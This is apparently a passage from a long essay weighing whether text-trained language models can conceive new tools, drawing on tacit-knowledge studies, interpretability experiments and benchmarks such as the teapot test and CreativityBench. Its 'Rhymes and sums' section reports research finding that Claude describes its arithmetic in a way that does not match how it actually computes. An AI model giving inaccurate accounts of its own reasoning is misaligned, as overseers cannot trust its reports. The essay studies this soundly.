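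Fedorenko and colleagues answer that not all such effects clearly come from the language areas, but they accept that words can help with some tasks. Taken together, the two sets of findings most plausibly mean that adults can reason without language but often reason better with it. Watumull goes further in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts, mainly so that people can communicate with themselves. He argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory, so the patients who reason without language remain a problem for his view.

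Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, asks which AI systems reason well. He argues that only systems with extensive training in language can reason across many subjects and combine information from several of them, and that networks trained for vision or board games can't. In his view, this is because language compresses information. Text discards most of the detail in a scene and keeps what people care about, which leaves far fewer possibilities for a predictor to consider. Half a minute of very low-quality video takes about 2.5 megabytes to store, while all of *War and Peace* takes about 3.

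This comparison uses existing systems, which differ in much more than whether they learned language. Lupyan and colleagues say that the most direct test would systematically compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. Rothschild limits his negative claim to AI systems of the time, so later systems trained mainly on video could overturn it. He leaves open how far language shapes thought in people.

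Compression can also remove details that an inventor needs. Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, and the answer was that the roll would move towards the low side. That depends on whether the roll is lying on its side or standing on its end, which a video would show but the question doesn't specify. Writers leave out details that don't matter to them, and a new tool may depend on a detail that hadn't mattered to anyone before.

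### Engines and lasers

In "The Mind's Eye", a 1977 article in *Science*, the historian Eugene Ferguson argued that engineers do much of their thinking in pictures. An engine designer can calculate how thick a wall must be, but has to arrange the parts largely by picturing them. The designer then makes a drawing so that another person can form a similar picture. Ferguson relied heavily on the notebooks of Renaissance engineers and on illustrated books of machines, in which the drawings hold much of the content. This historical evidence can't show how much engineers talked silently to themselves as they drew. It does show that they have long recorded and passed on designs in drawings, which would be missing from the training data of a model trained only on text.

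The text that accompanies a design may not be enough for even a skilled reader to build from it. The sociologist Harry Collins studied such a case in a 1974 paper, "The TEA Set". A Canadian defence laboratory had developed a new carbon dioxide laser, the TEA laser, and other laboratories were trying to copy it. Collins interviewed the scientists and traced where each group had got its information. No group had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with somebody who had already built one. Contact with a go-between who knew about the laser but had never made one was not enough, and some groups failed even with help from a successful builder.

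The laser didn't work if the wire between a capacitor and an electrode was too long. Early builders kept it short because they were copying a working design. They didn't know the length mattered, so they had no reason to mention it.

This evidence counts against even the weak reading of premise 2, that a skilled person could build something from a written account, because these readers were skilled and still needed more than the written account. But secrecy explains part of the gap, since the laboratories were rivals and didn't always volunteer what they knew. Some tacit knowledge can also be written down later, as the wire's length can once somebody has noticed that it matters. Riding a bike may be different, since a cyclist who reads a correct account of balance still has to practise.

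The problem of a wire left out of the laser's description applies less to software, because an exact copy of a program's text includes every part of the program. The text may still not explain why the programmer chose that design, but a system can run the program and see what it does.

### Hooks and wheels

In *Making tools isn't child's play* (2011), Sarah Beck and colleagues tested whether children could think of a tool for themselves. They put a small bucket with a handle at the bottom of a tall, transparent tube and gave children a straight pipe cleaner, which they could bend into a hook to lift the bucket out. Children aged three to five consistently failed to make the hook, and children did not do as well as adults until about age eight. After a demonstration, even the youngest made it easily. In a separate experiment, children aged four to seven who could choose between a hooked and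 a straight pipe cleaner picked the hooked one.

So young children can recognise the right tool and make it, but they rarely think of it. They also speak fluently and understand the problem when somebody explains it, which suggests that ordinary command of language is not enough to invent even a simple tool. The children did no better after a warm-up in which they could handle the objects, which is mild evidence for premise 1, that tools begin as ideas. But a short warm-up provides much less experience than years of working with wire.

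In 2002, a New Caledonian crow called Betty solved a similar problem without language by bending a wire into a hook. Researchers later found that wild crows of her species habitually bend twigs, so she may not have invented the method on the spot.

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues asked whether a tool can improve without anybody understanding it. They used a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each. Participants had five attempts to position the weights so that the wheel would roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. They worked in 14 chains of five people, and each person passed their last two arrangements, with the resulting speeds, to the next. Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights near the hub make it easier to turn, and an off-centre balance can give it a push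 at the start.

The wheels got faster from one participant to the next. To measure understanding, the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. Later participants did no better on this test than earlier ones. They had improved the device by keeping what worked, without gaining a better explanation of why it worked.

In another 14 chains, each person could also write down a theory for the next person. The written theories didn't make the wheels improve any faster. People usually wrote about only one of the two factors, and a person who received such a theory tended to explore that factor and learn less about the other. This result is a concern for a system that learns from text, because people's explanations were less reliable than the wheels they had made.

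The experiment also bears on premise 1, but only up to a point. The participants improved the wheel through many small adjustments, with no complete idea in advance. But Derex and colleagues had already conceived the wheel and decided that it should go fast, and the participants tuned it. A machine can do this kind of tuning too if it has an evaluator like the track, which scored every attempt whether or not anybody understood the result.

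### What the written record leaves out

The answer to the second question, whether the record holds enough for another kind of system, therefore depends on the tool. Text contains much of what Lupyan and colleagues describe, including names for parts, accounts of causes and reports of what happened. It leaves out much of the skill of making things, as well as details nobody thought to report, such as the length of the laser's wire.

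It also leaves out most failed attempts. The wheel experiment's rules let each person see only two of the previous person's five attempts. Something similar happens when inventors publish the version that worked but not their notebooks. The final design doesn't show which alternatives the inventor tried or why they failed, so a system that learns from such designs may propose the same failures again. An evaluator can reject them, but each rejection requires a test, which for a pump may mean building one.

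Being stuck leaves even less of a written record. Before having an idea, an inventor may spend weeks in which nothing they know will do the job, and they may have little to write down except that it isn't working. By the time they publish, they know the answer and can present the problem as though it led there naturally. In the star-graph task, models trained to predict the next token learned badly from text of this kind.

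In *Synthetic Invention Reasoning*, a proposal on an online forum, Daniel (2025) suggests generating the missing data. He argues that invention starts when a person recognises that their present methods can't reach a goal, and that language models in this position give answers that seem complete instead of identifying the problem. In the first of three stages, models reconstruct the reasoning that could have led to known inventions, such as the telescope, the transistor and PCR (a method of copying DNA), with some irrelevant or misleading ideas mixed in. They then receive goals that no tool in their data can achieve, and have to reason their way to a hypothetical tool that could. People or other models check that the reasoning is coherent and causally plausible, but not whether the tool is feasible. In the last stage, physics simulators, code execution or checks on engineering designs test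 the proposed tools, and the successes become new training examples.

Daniel offers this experiment for criticism and reports no results. In the first two stages, a model that reconstructs the invention of the telescope has only the written record to work from, so it has to make up any missing steps. The checkers could easily reward the kind of neat discovery story that inventors already tell afterwards. The last stage is more promising, because a simulator can show that a design fails even if no text mentions the failure. A system that kept those results, including the failed designs that Daniel's plan would not feed back, would have a record of getting stuck, which human inventors seldom leave.

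## What models trained on text represent, and how it differs from human thought

A model that predicts sentences about teapots may have learned about teapots themselves or only about the sentences. Premise 3, that a good enough model of language can author ideas for tools, is more plausible if the model has learned about teapots. Premise 4, that conceiving tools need not reproduce human cognition, depends on how the model represents what it has learned, because a network could know about teapots accurately and still use that knowledge in a way no person does. Researchers can now partly check what a network has learned and how it represents it by examining the network's internals.

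### A task that people do badly

People are poor at next-token prediction. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues paid 60 people to guess each token of web text before seeing it. They were right 29 per cent of the time. GPT-3, one of the largest models of its day, was right 56 per cent of the time, and a model more than a thousand times smaller beat every participant. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took them about five hours, and still scored around the average.

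The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, so people's unfamiliarity with word fragments may explain part of it. In a second experiment, people saw two candidate tokens and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. They did worse than a small version of GPT-2, though partly because people are bad at stating exact probabilities.

Yet people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and pick up on details that no reader would care about. Someone who needs to draw a circle only has to think of the teapot, without knowing how often other writers would have put "ruler". Beating people at prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model can do what people do with language.

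### Reading and altering a network

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these lists that go with a particular concept, such as Texas. One method is to train a small program, called a probe, to read a fact from the numbers. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* describes another, which is to train a substitute for part of the network that behaves in nearly the same way but has components that are easier to interpret. Both methods produce only hypotheses, because the numbers can carry information that the network never uses. To test a hypothesis, researchers alter the numbers and see whether the output changes as expected. For example, if they replace the pattern for Texas with the one for California, a model that was about to name Austin as the state capital should name Sacramento instead.

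The best-known early experiments used the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported training a network on lists of moves without giving it the board or the rules. Using a probe, they could still read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. This suggested that predicting a sequence can lead a network to represent what the sequence describes.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether such networks rely on the board when they learn something new. They trained networks of five designs on 20 million games. After training, nearly every move the networks rated most likely was legal. They then gave each network small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board would give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where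 1 means perfect consistency, the five designs scored between 0.56 and 0.70.

When the researchers trained a network to write out the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept as much of the board as it needed to predict moves, which was still a lot. A Transformer that had first learned to predict moves was 96 per cent accurate at judging which colour had more pieces, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

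If text has a similar effect, a model may not clearly distinguish objects that people write about in the same way. A teapot and a toast rack both appear in descriptions of breakfast, but only the teapot has a round base that someone could trace to draw a circle.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and he could predict their positions very accurately without knowing why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies:

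F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's pattern is enough to predict where a planet will be next month, but not to design a spacecraft, which leaves its ellipse as soon as its engine fires.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learned to predict the motion of planets would also learn the force that governs it. They trained a Transformer on coordinates from 10 million simulated solar systems, with no text. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

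The researchers also trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One contained a mass but no distance, so doubling the distance between two bodies would leave the force unchanged instead of cutting it to a quarter.

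A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could not have worked out that mass from the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to vary. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses and again got a meaningless formula. A comparison program recovered Newton's law from every sample, but its task was easier because the researchers gave it the true masses and positions.

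This experiment supports the objection that a system can predict its data without having the right explanation for it. Ellipses were enough to predict the orbits, so nothing in the training required the network to represent force. The experiment also weakens the optimistic argument about the bat farmer's cough, that steadily improving prediction will eventually produce a theory of the disease. The orbit network's predictions were already close to perfect, so improving them further would have done very little to make it learn gravity.

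Language models have an advantage over this network because their training text almost certainly includes Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments, with the true force at ten of them. The researchers asked the models to fill in the other forces, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the results across five solar systems were poor, so the models either failed to recognise that the law applied or failed to calculate with it. The test was small, and results from 2025 models are weak evidence about later ones.

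This matters more for tools the further a new tool departs from old ones. The participants in the wheel experiment made their wheel faster without understanding it, because they could test every attempt on the track. Understanding the mechanism becomes more valuable when the familiar pattern stops working. A drawing compass works because it holds the pencil at a fixed distance from a point. Someone who knows this can mark out a circle ten metres wide with a stake and a rope. The stake and rope look nothing like a compass, so a person who knew only what compasses look like would probably try to build a much larger compass instead.

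### Rhymes and sums

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model the company released in 2024. One of their cases, writing a rhyming couplet, resembles the star-graph task, where next-token training failed to teach networks to work back from a goal. The last word of the couplet's second line has to fit the rhyme, so a good writer chooses it before writing the words that lead up to it.

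The researchers gave the model a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model reworded the line to end in "habit". They also inserted the pattern for either "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases.

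So a model that writes one token at a time can choose a later word and write towards it. Whether or not we call this planning, the pattern for the last word affected the words before it. The researchers found such patterns in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always work this way or because their method missed some. Claude's later training may also have contributed to this ability. Choosing one rhyme in advance is also a much smaller task than deciding what a machine is for before describing its parts.

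The model's arithmetic is less like what people learn at school. It adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model's output described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

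Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to do sums and to explain them in different ways. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do them through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate. The same could happen with inventions. If a model proposes the teapot and explains that it was looking for something with a round base, the explanation may give a good reason to use a teapot without describing how the model arrived at it.

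The model also used the stored fact about 6 and 9 to predict the year in an academic citation, where no one had asked for a sum. Volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 should date from 1995. When the researchers replaced the stored fact with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model could apply the same general arithmetic in unfamiliar settings, while the orbit network's answers implied a different law of gravity for each sample. This is probably because sums appear in many kinds of text, so one reusable method helps with all of them, whereas the orbit network never needed to work out a force to predict orbits.

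These cases are a biased sample. The researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They call their examples existence proofs. Finding a mechanism in one poem or one sum shows that the model can work that way, but not how often it does.

### A resemblance to the human workspace

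A more ambitious comparison with people starts from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes side by side, and most of what they do never becomes conscious. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it, and people can talk about and reason with that information. For example, they can describe a plan to go shopping, but not how they keep their balance while walking.

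Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in several versions of Claude. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which change to the model's internal numbers would make it more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to separate a general tendency to mention a concept from the effects of a particular sentence. The resulting patterns show which concepts the model could readily put into words at a given moment.

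The model also reasons with these concepts when it doesn't mention them. When the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of 50 such questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order as the calculation passed through the layers.

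Other abilities don't depend on these patterns. While the model was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. Similarly, the character count behind Alexander's line-break example doesn't appear among the concepts the model is ready to mention unless someone asks a question that depends on it. When the researchers suppressed the workspace-like patterns more broadly, the model stayed fluent but struggled with complex reasoning.

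Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of the theory, responded to the paper at Anthropic's invitation. Their *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the finding a landmark. They suggest that brains and networks may both arrive at a workspace because it works well for flexible thinking. They also list large differences. The brain keeps information active through loops, while a Transformer passes it forward from layer to layer, and only the text it has already written feeds back in. The model seems to hold about six distinct ideas at once, while human working memory holds three or four items. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of events.

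In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, are more cautious about the word "workspace". They find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for both report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single system, since each could be available through a separate mechanism. Even a single system would not be enough to show that the model has the structure the theory attributes to the brain, in which specialised modules all receive the same information. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has this full structure, and they take no position on whether it has experiences. Most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download.

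A workspace should help in conceiving tools. Seeing that a teapot could guide a pencil means taking a fact that usually matters for pouring tea and using it for drawing. The swap experiments tested this kind of flexible use. But a workspace only makes information available, whether that information is true or false.

Another limitation is that the method, in its basic form, finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss a tool that nobody has invented, because that tool has no name. If a model were conceiving the first drawing compass, the method might show "hinge" and "pencil" becoming active together, but it could not show the idea of the compass.

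### Human likeness and invention

This evidence fits premise 4 well. Claude adds correctly by a method that it doesn't describe and that schools don't teach, so a system can reach the same result as a person in a different way. Claude also resembles people in some ways, such as choosing a rhyme early and working through intermediate steps in order. These similarities are neither necessary for the claim about tools nor evidence against it.

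Thinking as people do isn't enough for invention. The young children who failed to bend a pipe cleaner into a hook had human brains and presumably human workspaces, so a model could resemble them closely and fail in the same way. If Betty the crow really did come up with her hook herself, then an inventor needn't think like a person.

The Othello study suggests that it is better to look at how well a network's internal states match the game than at whether they resemble a human player's. Networks whose answers followed the board more consistently tended to do better at new tasks about the board. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task, but they came from only a few networks and one simple game. For the teapot, the equivalent would be to check whether a model has the shape of the base right and can use it when drawing.

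## Tests of finding new uses for objects

The teapot problem comes from a University of California, Berkeley experiment described in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023). The researchers gave children, adults and language models a goal without the usual tool for it, and asked which of three other objects would work. Tests like this are closer to invention than examining a network's internals is, because the model has to produce a solution.

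### The ruler and the teapot

One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The right answer was the teapot. In a separate condition, the researchers asked which of the same objects would "go best" with a compass. The right answer there was the ruler. A person or model that knows only which things belong together will do well on the matching question and badly on the drawing problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), has a similar example about holding a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The options were a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent, and the right answer was the plant pot.

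The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, who watched animations of the problems, and 30 adults. Five language models received the same text as the people. Their answers could change with the order of the options, so the researchers asked each question six times, once for every order. These are the percentages of right answers:

| | Which object goes with the tool? | Which object solves the problem? |
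|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Adults | 84.9 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4 | 83.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1 | 58.9 |
| Claude (2023 version) | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8 | 45.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9 | 8.9 |

Random guessing would score 33 per cent. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, scored 8.9 per cent, so it must have favoured a wrong answer. Yiu and colleagues report that the models tended to choose the ruler again, as we would expect from a system that relies on which words appear together.

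GPT-4 did better than the other models. It scored 9 points below the children on the problems, but that gap could be chance, since the standard errors were about 4 points for GPT-4 and 3 for the children. Its 20-point gap from the adults is much too large to be chance. Yiu and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-4 did better because its training included images or because of its later training on human feedback.

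All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't measure what current systems can do. Rerunning the same questions on a newer model wouldn't settle much either. A fair test would need new objects, because the teapot problem has been in print since 2023 and its answer may be in the model's training data.

### Imitation and innovation

Yiu and colleagues use the experiment to support their wider view that language models are a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries, which gives people access to what other people already know. They think it is a mistake to treat a model as an individual and ask how intelligent it is.

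They distinguish two abilities that cultures need, imitation and innovation. Imitation passes on existing knowledge and skill, and it includes modest generalisation. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Innovation produces new knowledge through contact with the world, and requires inferences that go well beyond what anyone has passed on. The two can conflict, as when children watch an adult perform a complicated sequence of actions. They will often copy all of it, including steps that plainly do nothing, which preserves the sequence but doesn't help them understand it.

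The researchers then propose using language models to test which abilities can be learned through imitation alone. If a model trained only on text can do something, people could in principle learn to do it that way too. If it can't, the ability may need direct contact with the world. The researchers conclude from the teapot test that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for tool innovation.

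"May" is the right word, but summaries of the study have tended to drop it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu says of AI that "it is not an innovator". But GPT-4 solved three quarters of the problems. By the paper's reasoning, this is some evidence that people could learn much of this ability from text and images, although GPT-4's training on human feedback complicates the inference. It is also hard to say where imitation ends. Plenty of people have written about tracing around plates and coins, so whether tracing a teapot lies outside what a model has read depends on how we describe it, as with the hinged and pointed objects in the argument about the Novelty Horizon.

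### Blickets

A person has to understand cause and effect to see that a teapot can guide a pencil. Yiu and colleagues therefore also discuss experiments with a blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks, called blickets, on it. Psychologists made up the word and the machine so that nobody could solve the task from memory. The machine may respond to any single blicket or only to a combination, and the learner has to work out which blocks are blickets and which kind of rule applies.

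Four-year-olds who could experiment freely with a virtual detector worked out which blocks were blickets and used them to start it. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models did not work out the right kind of rule. In some cases they cited the researchers' published articles on blickets as the source of their answers. This is a clear case of contamination, which means that a test's answers are in the training data.

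Some later models do much better. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) renamed the blickets "nexioms", a word that didn't appear in earlier literature, and let 102 adults and six language models choose their own tests. Two of the four objects were nexioms. When the machine needed both, GPT-5 identified the nexioms and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of 51 adults. When either one was enough, GPT-5 succeeded in all 24 trials, compared with 48 of 51 adults. Other models did much worse. DeepSeek's chat model succeeded in one of 24 trials when both nexioms were needed.

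Samiei and colleagues measure what a test teaches by how many explanations it eliminates. If N₁ explanations fit the evidence before the test and N₂ fit it afterwards, the gain in bits is

log₂(N₁ / N₂)

A simplified case shows why the rule that needs both objects is harder to learn. Suppose the learner already knows that exactly two of the objects A, B, C and D matter. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules (either object is enough, or both are needed), so there are 12 explanations. Suppose the pair is A and B. If either is enough, testing A alone lights the machine and leaves three explanations, a gain of 2 bits, and testing B alone then leaves one. If both are needed, testing A, B and C one at a time leaves the machine dark every time, and the number of explanations falls from 12 to 9, then 7, then 6. The learner has then gained 1 bit and knows the rule, but all six pairs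 are still possible, and the learner has to test objects together to find the right one.

The paper concludes that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers on the harder rule. But it defines top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The number of tests is a fairer comparison. In successful trials under the harder rule, GPT-5 used 10.4 tests on average, about as many as the adults (11.2) but more than the top adults (8.5). The study included no children, and the 24 trials covered only six arrangements, each repeated four times.

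These results supersede the 2023 finding that language models fail at this kind of task, at least for the best models. They don't show that learning to predict text was enough for success, because GPT-5 also had later training and received the result of each test it chose. Size and training still matter. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark by Dhole in which small language models improved with scale but remained far from revising their hypotheses flexibly.

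The experiment is also relevant to the tested-domain version of the claim, in which an evaluator scores the system's proposals. Some adults proposed tests but saw only the results of another person's tests. Under the harder rule, only 12 per cent of them identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of people who just watched another person's tests and 69 per cent of people who saw the results of their own. This is evidence about people, but it suggests that an inventor needs feedback on their own ideas rather than on somebody else's.

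### Pools and escape rooms

Two older benchmarks let models do more than choose among three objects. MacGyver, which Yufei Tian and colleagues released in 2023, contains more than 1,600 everyday problems that call for unusual uses of objects. In one, someone has to get debris off the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a pool noodle broken in half, a leaking pair of goggles and long tongs. The language models of the time often proposed physically impossible steps. People were more reliable on familiar problems but struggled with those that needed specialist knowledge.

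EscapeBench (2024) tested models in text versions of escape-room games, where they had to explore, collect objects and find non-obvious uses for them over many steps. Without hints, they got about 15 per cent of the way through on average. Both results, like the teapot scores, are now out of date.

### CreativityBench

Someone can pick the teapot for a bad reason, such as thinking that the spout will hold the pencil. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a model to name both the object and the part of it that would serve the purpose.

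GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, first wrote a catalogue of household objects. Each entry divides an object into parts. A pair of reading glasses, for instance, has a front frame, lenses, hinges, arms and arm tips. Each part has physical attributes, such as shape, material and rigidity, and state attributes, such as whether it is wet, full or easy to reach. These attributes determine the part's affordances, or the uses it allows. A lens is a rigid, fragile glass disc that normally focuses light. If someone breaks it, the sharp edge could cut thin material that is softer than glass, such as tape or paper.

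GPT-5.2 rated each unusual use from 1 (people would rarely do it) to 5 (most people would readily do it). Cutting with a broken lens got a 2 because it is dangerous and ruins the glasses. The finished catalogue has 3,816 entries and about 157,000 affordances. It lists the same object separately for different conditions, since an empty vacuum-cleaner bag can store things and a full one can serve as a cushion.

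The researchers then worked backwards from uses to problems. One example in their instructions to GPT-5.2 starts with a use for a sponge tip, applying a little moisture to a surface. The problem must not mention moisture or sponges. In the version they recommend, someone wants to treat a small stain on a fabric jacket before washing it, without treating the rest of the jacket, but has no spray bottle or wet cloth. The task is to find something they can use.

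To solve this, a model has to infer that the stain needs a small amount of liquid in one place. It then has to find a listed part that can hold liquid and release it over a small area, in this case the sponge tip. If it names the right object but the wrong part, it gets credit only for the object.

Before accepting a problem, GPT-5.2 compared the intended answer with the other parts of the same object and then with every part of the other candidate objects. If another part of the same object was better, the researchers chose a different affordance. If another object was better, as a damp paper towel probably would be, they left it out of the scene. The final tasks place the intended object among 3, 6, 9 or 12 others and list the attributes of every part.

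Ten models attempted about 14,000 of these tasks. On average they chose the right object in 51 per cent of cases, and both the right object and the right part in 19 per cent. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had the highest score, with both right in 26 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2, a much larger model, got both right in 18 per cent. Random guessing would find the right object roughly 14 per cent of the time and, since each object has about seven parts, would get both right roughly 2 per cent of the time. The models therefore did much better than chance, but they usually named the wrong part even when they chose the right object.

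Larger models did only a little better. Within the Qwen3 family, the score for object and part rose from 19 per cent with 4 billion parameters to 25 per cent with 14 billion and 26 per cent with 32 billion. All the models did better on common uses than on rare ones, which is what we'd expect if they depend on how often people have written about a use. They also did better when the other objects in the scene had similar affordances to the right one. Qian and colleagues suggest that, for example, several absorbent objects would be a clue that absorbency matters.

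Telling models to reason step by step through parts, attributes and affordances made little difference on a sample of about 1,400 tasks. GPT-5.2's score went from 14.2 to 14.0 per cent and Qwen3-32B's from 24.9 to 25.9. Meta's Llama-3-70B gained more, rising from 19.5 to 23.0. In an earlier trial on 100 MacGyver problems, similar instructions made a smaller OpenAI model's answers slightly more feasible but less creative, as judged by GPT-5.2.

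Scores fell sharply when models had to request each object's description instead of receiving them all at once. GPT-5.2 dropped to 8.3 per cent. It answered after fewer than three turns on average, and when it got both object and part wrong, it had usually never requested the right object's description. GPT-5, by contrast, tested nexioms patiently. The nexiom machine responded to every test, whereas in this task a model could settle on an idea without seeing any evidence against it.

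### Is the answer key right?

GPT-5.2 wrote the catalogue, the problems and the comparisons that confirmed each answer, while people supervised and checked samples. It then scored 18 per cent on those problems, because writing a problem is easier than solving it. The writer can start with a sponge tip and imagine a stain to use it on, but a solver given the stain has to search everything in the room for something that would work. The star-graph task has the same asymmetry.

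But GPT-5.2 had compared the intended answer with the alternatives and judged that none was better. When it later had to solve the same scene itself, it chose something else four times out of five. Either it is bad at searching for answers or its original comparisons were biased, which could easily have happened because the instructions told it which answer was intended.

As a human baseline, ten people with a background in science or engineering attempted 100 of the tasks. They chose the right object in 45 per cent of cases and the right object and part in 14.6 per cent, which is below GPT-5.2's score on the full set. Qian and colleagues attribute the low scores to the effort of keeping track of so many written descriptions. That seems plausible, since adults were right 96 per cent of the time in the teapot test, which used three familiar objects. When people saw the official answers with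 the arguments for them, they rated them 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness, a moderately positive score.

So a low score on CreativityBench doesn't show that a model lacks something people have. It could still show that the model's ideas wouldn't work, but the evidence for this conflicts. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared the wrong answers with the official ones and preferred the official ones more than 95 per cent of the time. However, it had already received the arguments for the official answers, so its preference isn't independent evidence. An analysis of the reasons found that physical errors were the most common, such as attributing a feature to an object that doesn't have it.

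The same judge rated how feasible each proposed action was, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2's correct answers averaged 4.4, and its answers with both the wrong object and the wrong part averaged 4.3. Qwen3-32B's correct answers averaged only 3.2. Qian and colleagues think Qwen3-32B is better at discovering unusual uses, while GPT-5.2 is better at reasoning about how to carry them out. It is also possible that GPT-5.2 often found a sensible solution that wasn't in the answer key.

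Qian and colleagues say they chose a single right answer to make measurement clear, and don't believe real problems have only one. That is reasonable for comparing models on the same test, but it makes the 19 per cent a poor estimate of how often a model can solve the problem, because nobody tried the rejected answers on an actual stain.

The test is also weak evidence about a system that can make many attempts, because the researchers scored one answer at a time. They found that more random sampling helped some larger models and hurt smaller ones, and they infer that repeated sampling may not be an effective strategy. But the tested-domain version needs only one good answer among many. If each try had an 18 per cent chance of success, 20 independent tries would produce at least one good answer about 98 per cent of the time. Real tries aren't independent, since a model may repeat the same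 mistake on a particular task, so somebody would have to measure the actual success rate over many tries.

Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.2. ChatGPT failed with blickets but GPT-5 succeeded with nexioms, so the CreativityBench scores may no longer hold either.

### From a new use to a new tool

The teapot test and CreativityBench both supply a list that includes the answer. An inventor has no such list, and the compass couldn't have appeared on one before somebody thought of it. Choosing a tool is easier than conceiving one for people too. The young children picked a ready-made hook but didn't think of bending a pipe cleaner into one. So a model that chose the teapot every time might still be unable to come up with a compass. MacGyver is a little closer to invention because a solver can combine several objects into something new, but the test still supplies the objects.

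Failing to find new uses for objects doesn't prove that a system can't invent tools, either. Someone could design a compass from geometry alone, without ever noticing that a teapot's round base can be used to draw a circle. An inventor can also choose a part's material and shape, which someone repurposing an object can't do.

The physical errors are a more serious worry. If a model's answer relies on a feature the teapot doesn't have, anyone with a teapot can spot the mistake. But when a tool doesn't exist yet, someone has to build or simulate it to catch the same kind of mistake, such as relying on a hinge to stay stiff when nothing holds it.

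Researchers also chose every goal in these tests, so even a perfect score would leave the open-ended version of the claim untested.

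## Experiments in which a model proposes tools and a test selects them

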